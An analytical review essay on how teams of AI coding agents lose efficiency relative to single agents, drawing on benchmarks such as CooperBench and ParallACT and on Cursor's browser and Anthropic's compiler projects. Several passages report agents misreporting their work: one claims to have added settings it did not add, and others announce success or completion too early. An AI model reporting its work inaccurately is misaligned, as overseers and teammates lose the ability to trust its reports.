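Khatua and colleagues read 50 traces from pairs that failed and sorted the causes into three groups. In 42% of cases, one agent clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work wouldn't exist (expectation). In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised (commitment). In the other 26%, communication broke down, for example when one agent asked which approach the other preferred and never got an answer.

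In one broken commitment, an agent promised to add two settings, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, and later reported that it had added both. The merged code contained only the first, and the program stopped with an error. In another failure, two agents agreed that a program should correct a photograph's rotation before cropping it. Their changes merged without a conflict, but the resulting function didn't contain the rotation step.

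The percentages are rough because assigning a cause requires judgement and 50 traces is a small sample. The researchers did check a longer list of visible symptoms against human labels, and the two agreed in 48 of 50 cases. In each example, the other agent had no way to check the claim. Khatua and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that models learn to distrust statements they can't verify, which is sensible with users but unhelpful with a teammate whose files they can't access.

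The benchmark's design offers a simpler explanation for part of the loss. Human programmers can open a colleague's branch, merge early, run the program and fix what breaks. The pairs in CooperBench never saw the combined code, while a single agent could run both features together repeatedly. A team with a final integration step would surely recover some of the loss.

Khatua and colleagues also chose tasks that were likely to cause conflicts. The paired features affect the same code, and the reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of tasks. A sensible manager would rarely give such features to two people at once. The comparison is fair for these tasks because the single agents had to add the same pairs of features, but it greatly overstates the loss to expect on work that divides cleanly.

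It is less clear whether better models will solve the problem. Among these five, coding ability was a poor predictor of teamwork. MiniMax M2 did much better alone than either Qwen model, yet it lost the largest share of its successes when working in a pair. Successful pairs sometimes coordinated well, for instance when one agent offered the other a choice between two fully specified plans. Khatua and colleagues expect that training could make this behaviour more reliable. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are from 2025, so their losses are weak evidence of how much the models of late 2026 would lose.

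### Full instructions for both agents

CooperBench divides information as well as labour, because each agent reads only one of the two feature descriptions. Part of the loss could come from what each agent didn't know. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tried to separate the effect of dividing information from that of dividing labour, using 51 small Python classes. A class combines data with the functions that use it, including a constructor, which sets up the data. For example, one class in the study stores students and their test scores, and its functions add a score or find the best student.

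Chacón Sartori assigned the functions alternately to two agents that worked at the same time and couldn't communicate. One was told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, which look up each item by a key such as a student's name. These formats are incompatible in most code. A program then joined the two halves. Unlike the pair, the single agent could see the constructor and wasn't told which format to use.

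Both arrangements worked from four versions of the specification, each with less detail than the last. The table gives the average share of tests passed with Claude Sonnet 4.

| Specification | Single agent | Two agents | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30 |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 35 |
| Short descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% | 30 |
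| Names of functions and their inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, produced a similar pattern. Across both models and all four versions of the specification, the gap between the single agent and the pair ranged from 25.5 to 38.8 points. Better specifications were very useful, but they helped the single agent about as much as the pair. Even with the fullest specification, the gap was 30.4 points for Sonnet 4 and 25.5 for Haiku 4.5, which suggests that missing information was not the whole problem.

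The constructor complicates that argument, because even with the fullest descriptions the pair had to guess something the single agent could read. Chacón Sartori therefore ran another experiment in which some pairs could see the constructor and had to leave it unchanged. With the fullest descriptions, the single agent scored 88.4%, pairs that could see the constructor scored 70.8%, and pairs that couldn't scored 59.3%. The total gap of 29.1 points divides as follows:

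88.4 − 59.3 = (88.4 − 70.8) + (70.8 − 59.3) = 17.6 + 11.5

Hiding the constructor lowered the pair's score by 11.5 points. Even when both agents had the full descriptions and the same constructor as the single agent, the pair scored 17.6 points lower than the single agent. This supports Yan's argument that a shared starting context isn't enough.

But 17.6 points is probably too high an estimate of what two ordinary agents would lose, because Chacón Sartori created the disagreement by giving the agents opposite preferences. When both agents could see the constructor, one might have had to preserve a dictionary while following an instruction to use lists, so some of the loss may come from contradictory instructions. The agents had the same opposite preferences in this experiment, so the persistence of the gap there doesn't support the paper's claim that the preferences didn't produce it. The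 paper has no control pair of agents without imposed preferences.

The pair was also at a disadvantage because it ran at a setting that makes a model's output more varied, while the single agent ran at the most predictable one. The division of work was about as bad as possible, because it alternated the functions of one class between the two agents, the reverse of the information hiding that Parnas recommended. The result is good evidence that shared instructions don't guarantee compatible code, but it provides little evidence about the loss when a team divides a program at sensible boundaries.

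### A third agent repairs the class

For example, with the barest specification of the class that stores test scores, the first agent created an empty list of scores, while the second created an empty dictionary and stored each score under a combination of student and course. When the program joined the halves, the second agent's functions tried to use the first agent's list as a dictionary, and the class passed none of its 31 tests.

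Chacón Sartori then asked a third agent to combine the two halves. With only the names of the functions and their inputs, it produced a class that passed 14 tests. When it also had an automatic report of the conflicts between the halves, its class passed only 2. With the full specification and no report, its class passed 30, the same as the single agent's.

The averages across 53 classes showed the same pattern, but less strongly. The third agent passed 52.7% of tests with the bare specification, whether or not it had the conflict report. With the full specification it passed 88.9%, about the same as the single agent's 88.3%, and adding the report lowered this to 82.3%. The report was usually accurate in the barest condition of the main experiment, where 29 of the 30 classes it flagged did fail. But an agent that learns that one half uses a list and the other a dictionary still doesn't know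 which one the rest of the program needs.

Chacón Sartori concludes that teams should prioritize specifications over tools for detecting conflicts. The experiment supports this, but the recovery may have little to do with merging. An agent with the full specification can ignore both halves and write the whole class itself, which would explain why it scored the same as a single agent and would mean that the first two agents' work was wasted.

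## January to October 2026: large agent teams and developers' revised advice

In CooperBench, a pair of agents has to change only about a hundred lines of code in total. In early 2026, developers at Cursor and Anthropic ran much larger teams on programs of 100,000 lines or more. Cursor's agents wrote a web browser, and Anthropic's wrote a C compiler that can build the Linux kernel. These are the strongest practical cases for agent teams, because the programs largely worked and were far bigger than anything in the controlled experiments. But neither company reports giving the same job and budget to a single agent, so the projects don't show whether a team does such work better.

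### Twenty agents waiting for one file

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, began its browser project with a single agent. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and then kept telling it to continue. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the model wrote good code in small pieces, but lost track of its work, announced success far too early and got stuck on complicated details. He later switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely. His software could then produce a simple browser without JavaScript, but he expected one agent to take far too long to build a complete engine, so he built a team, mainly for speed. He wanted to know whether ten times the computation would produce ten times the useful work.

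In the first team, every agent had the same role. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how they coordinated through a shared file, in which each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two agents could claim the same task. But agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

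Amdahl's law, a standard formula from parallel computing, shows how little more agents would have helped. If only one agent at a time can do a share *s* of the work, then *n* agents are faster than one by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

For twenty agents to be only two or three times as fast as one, *s* has to be between about 30% and 47%. At 37%, even a thousand agents would be only 2.7 times as fast. The formula counts time lost to forgotten locks as work, so a more careful design could have lowered *s*.

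Lin then removed the lock. Agents could read the file at any time, but their updates failed if another agent had changed the file since they read it. This was more reliable, but the agents made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, which Lin blames on the lack of hierarchy. As a result, no agent built a feature from start to finish.

### Planners that write no code

Lin's next design gave the agents different jobs. A planner wrote the plan, an executor was responsible for carrying it out, workers did the individual tasks, and a judge decided after each round whether to start another. This solved many of the coordination problems. However, the slowest worker held up everyone else, as in Anthropic's research system, and the plan couldn't easily change when new problems turned up.

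Lin then merged the planner and executor into one agent and later dropped the judge. The combined agent had to plan, explore, assign tasks, review code, make edits, merge the results and decide when the job was finished. It began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and report the work as complete when it wasn't.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of its area to a subplanner, which can delegate further in the same way. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and has no information about the larger system. Workers never message each other, and each reports only to the planner that wrote its task. With 300 workers, this requires 300 channels, compared with 44,850 by Brooks's formula if all the workers could message one another.

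A worker reports what it did, along with its concerns, its findings and any departures from the task. For example, a worker adding tables to the browser might report that the existing code measures text incorrectly, and the planner could then create a task to fix it. Planners keep receiving these reports after they have assigned all their tasks. The reports include some of the information that a subagent's final message normally leaves out, but only what the worker selects.

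Lin also tried having one agent, the integrator, control quality and handle merging. With hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck, so he removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. He also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. The requirement had meant that one typo could stop the whole team, because many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Without the requirement, the team peaked at about 1,000 commits (recorded changes) an hour. Lin says the error rate stayed small and steady, and he suggests having an agent clean up a copy of the code before each release.

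Cursor's team tolerated inconsistencies and relied on some agent to repair them soon afterwards. This is sensible for errors that are easy to notice, such as code that no longer compiles, but less safe for an error such as an invoice page that charges pence as pounds, because the page still compiles and no other agent has a reason to look at it.

### What a million lines amounted to

The agents worked on the browser for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code. According to The Decoder, web pages are recognisable in the browser but have visible glitches. Simon Willison, a developer who had predicted a result of roughly this quality for 2029, said he might have been off by three years.

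Cursor's chief executive had said that the browser's engine was written from scratch and included its own JavaScript engine. But nindalf, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, found that the project's outside libraries included ones for reading web pages, reading style sheets and running JavaScript. The commenter also complained that the code didn't compile. Lin then published a newer version that he said fixed the build. He later acknowledged that the agents had used some libraries they could have replaced with their own code, and blamed instructions that hadn't ruled this out. The instructions for a later run listed libraries that agents must not use, which corrected the problem. By July 2026, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin was calling the browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

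The closest thing to a single-agent comparison came from a developer known as embedding-shapes, who was annoyed by the publicity. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how this developer spent three days directing one Codex agent. The agent wrote a 20,000-line browser that displays pages with their styling and uses no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison puts Cursor's browser at about 1.6 million lines, or 80 times as many.

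A person steered the single agent throughout, and nobody scored the two browsers on the same tests, so this was not a controlled comparison. It still suggests that lines of code are a poor measure of what Cursor's team achieved, and that one agent with a person guiding it can accomplish a surprising amount.

### Sixteen agents write a compiler

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes a project with a clearer measure of success. He had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 use Rust to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The agents had no internet access, no orchestrator and no way to message one another.

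Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the later claim and that agent chose another. When an agent finished, it merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the claim. A new session then started with an empty context. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini says the agents could handle them.

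Cursor's agents had failed with a fairly similar system of locks. One likely reason is that Cursor's lock covered a single file that every agent needed, while each of Carlini's claims covered one task, so a claim that an agent forgot to delete blocked only that task. Carlini's agents also had less need to decide which problems mattered. They usually took the "next most obvious" one, and failing tests gave them a long list of these. Agents with equal roles may therefore not need a hierarchy when something else divides up the work.

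Each new session started with an empty context and, on a large project, spent a lot of time working out where things stood, so Carlini told the agents to maintain progress files. He also made the tests print only a few lines, to keep the context uncluttered, and added a quick mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample varied between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could check whether its own change had broken something.

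Some agents had permanent specialities. One looked for duplicate code, because language models often rewrite functions that already exist. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of its output, the documentation and the overall design. Brooks wanted one person to design a system before a team built it. Carlini set some of the design himself in advance and had an agent make it more coherent afterwards.

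### When every agent finds the same bug

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one to fix. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis. The agents got stuck when they moved on to the Linux kernel. Because the kernel is one enormous program, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents did no better than one.

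Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC, an established C compiler he trusted. The test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again until it had narrowed down the fault.

This made parallel work possible again. Suppose, hypothetically, that the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler miscompiles 20 of them. If every agent uses it to compile all 1,000, they all hit the same first failure. If each agent instead uses it on its own random 50 files, each selection contains one miscompiled file on average, and the chance that two agents' selections share one is only about 5%. An agent with one such file can find it in about six rounds by switching half of the remaining suspects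 back to GCC each time, since six halvings are enough for up to 64 files.

This method still missed some bugs. Two files could each work when tested against a reliable reference but fail together, so Carlini had to search separately for such pairs. Teams have the same difficulty with their own changes, which can work individually but fail when combined.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a total cost of just under $20,000, or about $10 per session and 20 cents per line of the finished compiler. They wrote 1,400 tokens per finished line, although a line of code might average ten. The rest presumably went on reasoning, tool calls and code that later changed. Without a single-agent run for comparison, there is no way to tell how many of those extra tokens were due to coordination.

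The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor, as well as large programs such as PostgreSQL and FFmpeg. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It also has serious gaps. It uses GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage exceeds 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable program, were still buggy. The programs it produces are slower than those GCC produces with its optimisations switched off.

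Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, reviewed the code. Willison quotes him in *The Claude C Compiler* as calling it a "competent textbook implementation", the sort a strong undergraduate team might produce. That is high praise for two weeks of unattended work, but it also means the compiler is well short of a professional product.

Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke something that already worked. Carlini introduced automatic tests for every change, but the problem persisted, and he thinks the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Sixteen agents may instead have left the design too tangled to extend. A single agent on the same model might have had the same difficulty, but nobody has tried. Carlini also compared models on the project, and Opus 4.5 had been unable to compile any large real program, so at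 least some of the success came from the model.

### Goals that a test can check

In April 2026 Yan suggested that the browser, the compiler and a similar project to speed up a model-training script succeeded because each had a simple goal that a program could verify. Most software lacks such a goal because it also depends on people's taste and decisions.

The compiler fits this explanation well, since GCC can supply the right answer for almost any C program. But the kernel episode suggests that a team also needs tests that check parts of the work separately, so that the agents can divide it. Whether Linux starts is a very clear test, but sixteen agents were stuck on it until Carlini found a way to test a few files at a time.

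The browser is the opposite case, and it also supports Yan. Web standards are very detailed, and conformance suites already exist to test whether a browser follows them. Willison (2026), writing about Cursor's project, called these suites the "cheat code" for building a browser. Lin's agents had the most trouble with decisions that the standards and tests didn't cover, such as which feature to build first. When he told them to implement the standards, they spent time on obscure, rarely used features. They gave performance too little weight until he set explicit requirements and time limits. The first version's architecture was also unsuitable for a full browser.

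Conversions of existing programs have a similar advantage, because the old version shows what the new one should do. In three weeks, Cursor's agents replaced one interface library with another in Cursor's own product, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. Lin reported that the new version passed the early automatic checks but still needed careful review. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner converted Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust using about 50 workflows under one engineer.

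The checks also have to come from outside the agent team. The developer kiankyars (2026) had Claude, Codex and Gemini jointly build a small database engine modelled on SQLite, and reported that the engine passed all 282 tests the agents had written. On an independent suite, it passed 64 queries and failed many others because it didn't support the parts of SQL they used. The agents' tests covered only what they had built, which was a fraction of what SQLite does.

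In July 2026 Cursor gave its old and new agent teams the same job of rebuilding SQLite in Rust from the documentation. According to The Decoder, every version of the new team passed the whole test suite, while the old one got bogged down in merge conflicts. Both had the same checkable goal, so the organisation of the team must have mattered too. The choice of models made a large difference to the cost, which Hyrax's company blog post *Harness > Model* (2026) puts at between $1,339 and $10,565 for the four versions of the new team.

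Yan's explanation is therefore mostly right about why these projects were feasible, but good tests also help a single agent, so it is little help in deciding whether the projects needed teams. None of them tested a team on work that depends mainly on judgement. A developer quoted by Willison (2026) struggled with such work even when he directed the AI himself. He spent weeks exploring architectures that seemed productive and then collapsed, and concluded that implementation has a right answer, at least locally, but design doesn't.

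### A reviewer without the coder's context

In an April article, Yan revised his June 2025 advice. He still thought that agents writing in parallel make too many conflicting choices, but he now recommended teams in which one agent makes all the changes and the others contribute information, criticism or advice.

Cognition's clearest success was code review. When Devin finishes a change, it submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main program. A separate agent, Devin Review, then reads the changed lines and any other code it needs. It starts without the user's instructions or Devin's trace. By Cognition's count, it finds an average of 2 bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe, such as logic errors, missed cases and security holes.

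Code review had barely raised ChatDev's quality score, but most of the bugs that Devin Review looks for wouldn't have affected that score.

Yan gives two reasons why review worked best without shared context. The reviewer avoids context rot, and it has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it is free to question things the coder took for granted. For instance, if a user asks for an insecure way of storing passwords, Devin may simply comply, while the reviewer sees only the insecure code, not the request.

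This qualifies Yan's earlier principle that agents should share full traces. Shared context helps agents make compatible decisions, but it also passes on mistakes. Suppose Devin decides early on that a shop's prices are in pounds when they are in pence. A second writer that reads this in the trace will write code that matches Devin's, and both will be wrong. A reviewer that hasn't read the trace may open the pricing code and notice the error. The reviewer can work with less context because it doesn't add code that has to fit with Devin's.

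Judging the reviewer's complaints still requires the full context, because some of them concern things the user deliberately asked for. Cognition leaves this to Devin. Without this filter, the two agents can get stuck in a loop, disobey the user or start work that nobody requested. Brooks's surgeon could similarly ignore the copilot's advice.

Cognition sells both products and did not publish results for a reviewer that saw the trace, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It is also unclear which of Yan's reasons matters more. Adding a one-page summary of the coder's assumptions to the reviewer's empty context would help to separate them, because the reviewer would still have a short context but no longer an independent view. The reviewer often finds new bugs on its second or third pass, so it misses some on the first. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) similarly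 recommends subagents for code review because they don't inherit the main conversation's assumptions and blind spots, according to @IT's Japanese summary (2026).

### Asking a stronger model

Large models are expensive, so Cognition tried letting its own small, fast model, SWE-1.5, do the work and consult a stronger "smart friend", Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it had difficulty. It found that an agent should share everything in this setup.

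The small model has to decide when to ask for help and what to include, and it may not recognise that a task is too hard for it. Cognition addressed the problem of what to include by sending the stronger model a copy (a fork) of the small model's entire context, with a broad question such as what to do next. If the small model never opened an important file, the stronger one should tell it to read the file and ask again, instead of guessing the contents.

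A fork is much cheaper than continuous sharing. The single agent in the earlier example processes about 10 million tokens over 100 steps. A stronger model that reads the whole trace once, at the halfway point, adds 100,000 tokens, or 1%. The cost would rise by more than 1%, because the stronger model costs more per token and can't use the small model's stored text.

The adviser needs more context than the reviewer because advice on the next step has to fit with everything the agent has already decided. The reviewer judges whether the result is any good, and knowing why the coder made each decision can make faults in the result harder to see.

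Yan admits that the original pairing didn't really work, because SWE-1.5 was too weak to choose when to query the other model and what to ask it. He reports, without figures, real gains on difficult problems when Claude and GPT models of similar strength query each other and each does the work it is best at.

Anthropic has published cost and performance figures for its own models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, which consulted the larger Fable 5 about once per task, reached around 92% of Fable 5's performance on a set of software tasks at 63% of the cost, or nearly one and a half times the performance per dollar. Measuring how much the advice contributed would also require Sonnet 5's score without it.

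### Managers with child agents

Cognition also offers a version of Devin that manages other Devins. The manager divides a large job, such as a feature that needs ten pull requests, starts child agents to do the parts and combines their results. Yan says making this coherent took more work than expected. Managers gave overly detailed instructions despite having limited context about the code. They also assumed that the child agents had information that only the manager had seen. If a child agent found something that affected another's work, it didn't report this to the manager unless Cognition had arranged for it to do so. Yan attributes this to models not having been trained in settings where such messages mattered.

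This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the rule of a single writer. If several child agents change the code for one feature at the same time, there are several writers, even if a manager chose their tasks. Yan argues that the manager keeps the decisions from fragmenting, but he presents no measurements and describes the communication problems as unsolved.

The design is close to Cursor's planners and workers, so two companies that had started from very different positions now recommended similar designs. Yan calls unstructured groups of agents that negotiate with each other "mostly a distraction". Cursor's experience with equal agents supports him, and Carlini's compiler is only a partial counterexample, because his agents never negotiated.

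### Folding subagents back into one agent

Many companies had built agent teams for customer service and office work, and in October 2026 Anthropic advised them to consider using fewer agents. Its *Building agents* (2026) recommends merging many specialised subagents into the main agent and giving it "skills", which are sets of instructions that it loads only when it needs them. For example, a shop with separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns could instead have one agent handle the whole conversation and load the returns instructions when a customer wants to send something back.

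Anthropic reports that in comparisons at several companies, a single agent with skills frequently outperformed a team of subagents, often at a lower cost and with less delay. It also frequently outperformed a single agent given every instruction in one long prompt. One company found that having about a dozen specialist agents made it hard to keep a consistent style. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, adds that one customer measured the single agent at roughly twice the speed of its previous team. The article also lists problems Anthropic saw in large organisations, including details lost in handovers and departments that each tested only their own subagent, so that nobody measured the overall result.

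Anthropic complains that multi-agent systems often copy the organisation chart of the company that builds them, as ChatDev did deliberately in 2023. According to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology site, Sierra, which builds agents for businesses, had the same problem internally. It gave its staff separate agents for customer service, data analysis, engineering and sales, then merged them into one because employees found it a burden to choose between them and tasks that involved several departments lost their context.

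Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations: when a long context measurably harms the main agent's performance, when the system can run tasks in parallel and discard their contexts afterwards, and when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions. For programming, its April guide suggests considering subagents for tasks that require exploring ten or more files or have at least three independent parts.

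Anthropic's advice to use fewer agents is based on the experience of unnamed customers, mostly in work other than software development, and has no published scores behind it. It is somewhat credible because Anthropic charges by the token and so has little to gain from giving it. The advice also fits the earlier evidence, since departments that handle the same customer share many decisions.

Kent Beck, a programmer known for his work on software testing, objects more broadly in *Genie Lessons* that teams of coding agents often move the work of coordination from the system to the engineer. The compiler project partly supports this. Carlini says that most of his effort went into the tests and the agents' environment, and the $20,000 doesn't include his time. A single agent would also have needed good tests, but not a way to stop sixteen agents from fixing the same bug.

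Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven coding agents and found that none is built on AutoGen or any other general-purpose agent library. They also studied Omnigent, a Databricks program that manages other companies' coding agents. The developers of mini-SWE-agent, which has no subagents, report scores on SWE-bench Verified in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The scores come from different models and dates, and the benchmark has known faults, but these results give little reason to think that fixing a bug requires a team of agents.

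## June to November 2026: what communication and better task division recover

Giving a whole job to one agent isn't always practical in a large company, where two programmers may each ask their own agent to change the same code without knowing about the other's request. In 2026 researchers tested ways to reduce the coordination loss, both in this situation and in ordinary agent teams. They let agents exchange messages, had them take turns, moved their communication into files, and divided the code more carefully.

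### Two requests for the same code

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 pairs of requirements for 11 open-source projects. One requirement in each pair comes from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The researchers or GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other as a request that a different programmer might make. The agents in CooperBench knew they were teammates, but ParallACT also tests agents that don't know about each other.

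The paper calls 85 of the pairs contradictory, although a program can satisfy both requirements in each pair. They are difficult because both requirements change the same code, and mechanically combining two correct solutions fails. One pair concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether text is a valid variable name. One programmer wants the function to give the same answers in Python 2 and Python 3, rejecting `True`, `False`, `None` and names with accented letters such as "křížek". The other wants an optional setting, `allow_dotted`, that accepts dotted names such as `foo.bar`.

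When Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on these requests separately, one replaced the body of the function and the other added the new setting to the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but no merge of the two passed both sets. A correct joint version splits the name at the dots and applies the new rules to each piece. Opus 4.8 wrote a correct version when a single agent had both requirements and when two agents took turns, but not in any parallel arrangement.

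In the other 70 pairs, which the paper calls complementary, one agent's code has to use what the other's produces, and neither solution passes the final test alone. One such pair involves Vuls, a tool that looks up devices in databases of known security holes. One agent has to write code that recognises FortiSwitch network switches and outputs a standard name for their hardware. The other has to write code that chooses the standard names for a device's software based on the hardware Vuls has already recognised. The software agent did not know that another agent was working on the hardware name, so it wrote code to produce it too. The edits conflicted, and keeping both would have listed the hardware twice. Telling the agents about each other was enough to solve this pair.

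### How much each arrangement recovered

Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Mediratta and colleagues also ran three models with downloadable weights, from Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM, on all 155 pairs, using two harnesses for each model. The table shows the share of pairs in which the final code passed every test. The numbers in brackets are token costs relative to the single agent's, with each kind of token weighted by its approximate price.

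| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) | 60% (1.00) | 72% (1.00) |
| Orchestrator and two subagents | 58% (1.58) | 77% (1.18) | 46% (0.66) | 59% (0.55) |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% (1.18) | 77% (1.12) | 60% (1.06) | 71% (0.96) |
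| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% (1.17) | 57% (1.14) | 19% (1.02) | 53% (1.05) |
| Parallel, aware but unable to communicate | 26% (1.14) | 60% (1.21) | 19% (0.99) | 58% (1.04) |
| Parallel, messages through a shared file | 20% (1.42) | 63% (1.43) | 24% (1.30) | 66% (1.18) |
| Parallel, with each other's requirement and messages | 56% (2.74) | 83% (1.31) | 48% (1.59) | 71% (1.24) |

Messaging alone recovered little. The best messaging arrangement for Opus 4.8 gave each agent its own inbox and told both to stop at fixed points and compare plans. It reached 32% and 77%, at 2.23 and 1.39 times the single agent's cost, respectively.

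The orchestrator had both requirements but had to leave all the programming to two subagents. With Opus 4.8, its results weren't significantly worse than the single agent's, though it cost more. With the open models, its results were clearly worse. The low token costs in that row, 0.26 in one configuration, are hard to believe because starting two more agents should not cost less than running one. The harnesses may not have counted all of the subagents' tokens.

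The separate results for each agent show where the contradictory pairs were lost. When two Opus 4.8 agents worked unaware of each other, one agent's code passed its own tests in 68% of pairs, the other's in 92%, and at least one of them in 98%. Both therefore passed in

68% + 92% − 98% = 62%

of pairs, exactly the single agent's success rate. The agents were thus good enough programmers to match the single agent, but only 16% of the combined programs worked.

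Access to the tests didn't solve this. When each agent could run the tests for its own requirement, its own code passed them 98% of the time, but the merged code passed both sets only 38% of the time. A single agent with both sets of tests succeeded 98% of the time.

Mediratta and colleagues also read every failed Opus 4.8 run from the single agent and the parallel arrangements. In 92% of the single agent's failures, the code didn't do what the tests required. In 58% of the parallel failures on contradictory pairs, each half passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed. Nearly all of these had a merge conflict. Failures on complementary pairs were harder to spot, since 53% merged without a conflict and then failed because the agents had chosen different names, inputs or data formats.

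These losses are probably larger than they would be in a real project. The researchers chose pairs that clash, so the results don't show how often such clashes happen. ParallACT also merges the finished changes without letting either agent repair the result. It tries joining the two sets of edits directly, then an ordinary Git merge, then CooperBench's small merging model, and counts a success if any of them works. Carlini's agents could fix conflicts before uploading their changes.

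### Taking turns

Having one agent finish before the other started recovered most of the loss at almost the same cost as unaware parallel work. The later agent didn't need to know the other's requirement. In the Ansible case, it found a function that already had the stricter rules and added the dotted names to it. The later agent could see the earlier agent's implicit decisions in the code, as Yan recommended in 2025.

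However, later agents sometimes deleted earlier agents' work. They removed at least half of their predecessor's new lines in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs, compared with 5% on complementary pairs. Both requirements passed in 26% of the sequential runs where this happened, compared with 55% of the others.

Showing the later agent the history of edits doubled the rate at which it overwrote earlier work, from 15% to 30%, although Mediratta and colleagues had expected the history to protect that work. Agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own requirement and replaced them. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the agent that another had worked in the repository and that it should "continue from that state", but not that the other agent had a different job. Adding a sentence to explain this might have prevented many of the mistakes.

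Giving each agent a second turn raised the cost to 1.88 times the single agent's on contradictory pairs and 1.49 times on complementary pairs, but did not significantly improve Opus 4.8's results. The open models solved 60% of contradictory pairs in one order and 46% in the other.

Turn-taking also gives up the speed of parallel work. Mediratta and colleagues argue that it becomes impractical when hundreds of programmers use agents on the same code, because each agent would have to wait for all the others. But agents could do most of their work in parallel and take turns only to merge, with each agent responsible for making its changes fit the code already merged. ParallACT does not test this arrangement, which is close to how human programmers work.

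### Agents that write early and read late

Many messages in CooperBench were vague or inaccurate, but ParallACT's Opus 4.8 agents wrote better ones. Both agents sent messages in at least 94% of runs, and 88% of the conversations about contradictory pairs discussed the code that both agents needed to change. In 59% of these conversations, the agents agreed on something concrete, such as a name or who would edit what.

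Agents often read each other's messages too late or not at all. They usually sent a message before they began editing, but they checked for replies mainly at the start and end of their work. About a third of messages went unread, and only 21% to 23% reached the recipient before its first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished.

On contradictory pairs, 61% of runs with a concrete agreement still had a merge conflict, and only 19% of those passed. In some runs, the agents agreed on a design and then both wrote it into the same function. Their versions behaved the same, but differences in variable names, quotation marks or import order were enough to stop a line-by-line merge. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other. The agents needed to agree on who would write the code as well as what to build. The CooperBench pairs, by contrast, had concentrated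 on where to edit and neglected the behaviour of the code.

When agents knew each other's requirement, they gave the disputed code to one agent in 85% of their conversations about contradictory pairs, and merge conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to under a fifth. Runs in which one agent owned the disputed code passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without an owner, although there were only about seven of those. In 15% of runs, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew.

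### Whether parallel agents need the full context

Yan argued that agents should share full traces because any detail might matter. In ParallACT, two Opus 4.8 agents that shared only their requirements and some messages recovered 40 of the 46 points lost on contradictory pairs and 26 of the 29 lost on complementary ones. This is good evidence that two agents on a fairly small task can coordinate without reading each other's traces. But they did this partly by giving the disputed code to a single writer, which Yan also recommends. On contradictory pairs, the two agents cost more than twice as much as agents that took turns, with about the same success rate.

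*The Specification Gap* seems to suggest the opposite, because its pairs still did much worse than a single agent even when both agents had the full specification. Differences in experimental design probably explain the conflict. Chacón Sartori's agents had opposite instructions about how to store data and couldn't communicate, so neither could take over the shared part of the class or find out which format the other had chosen. ParallACT's agents could ask each other, and they were changing existing programs in which many such choices had already been made.

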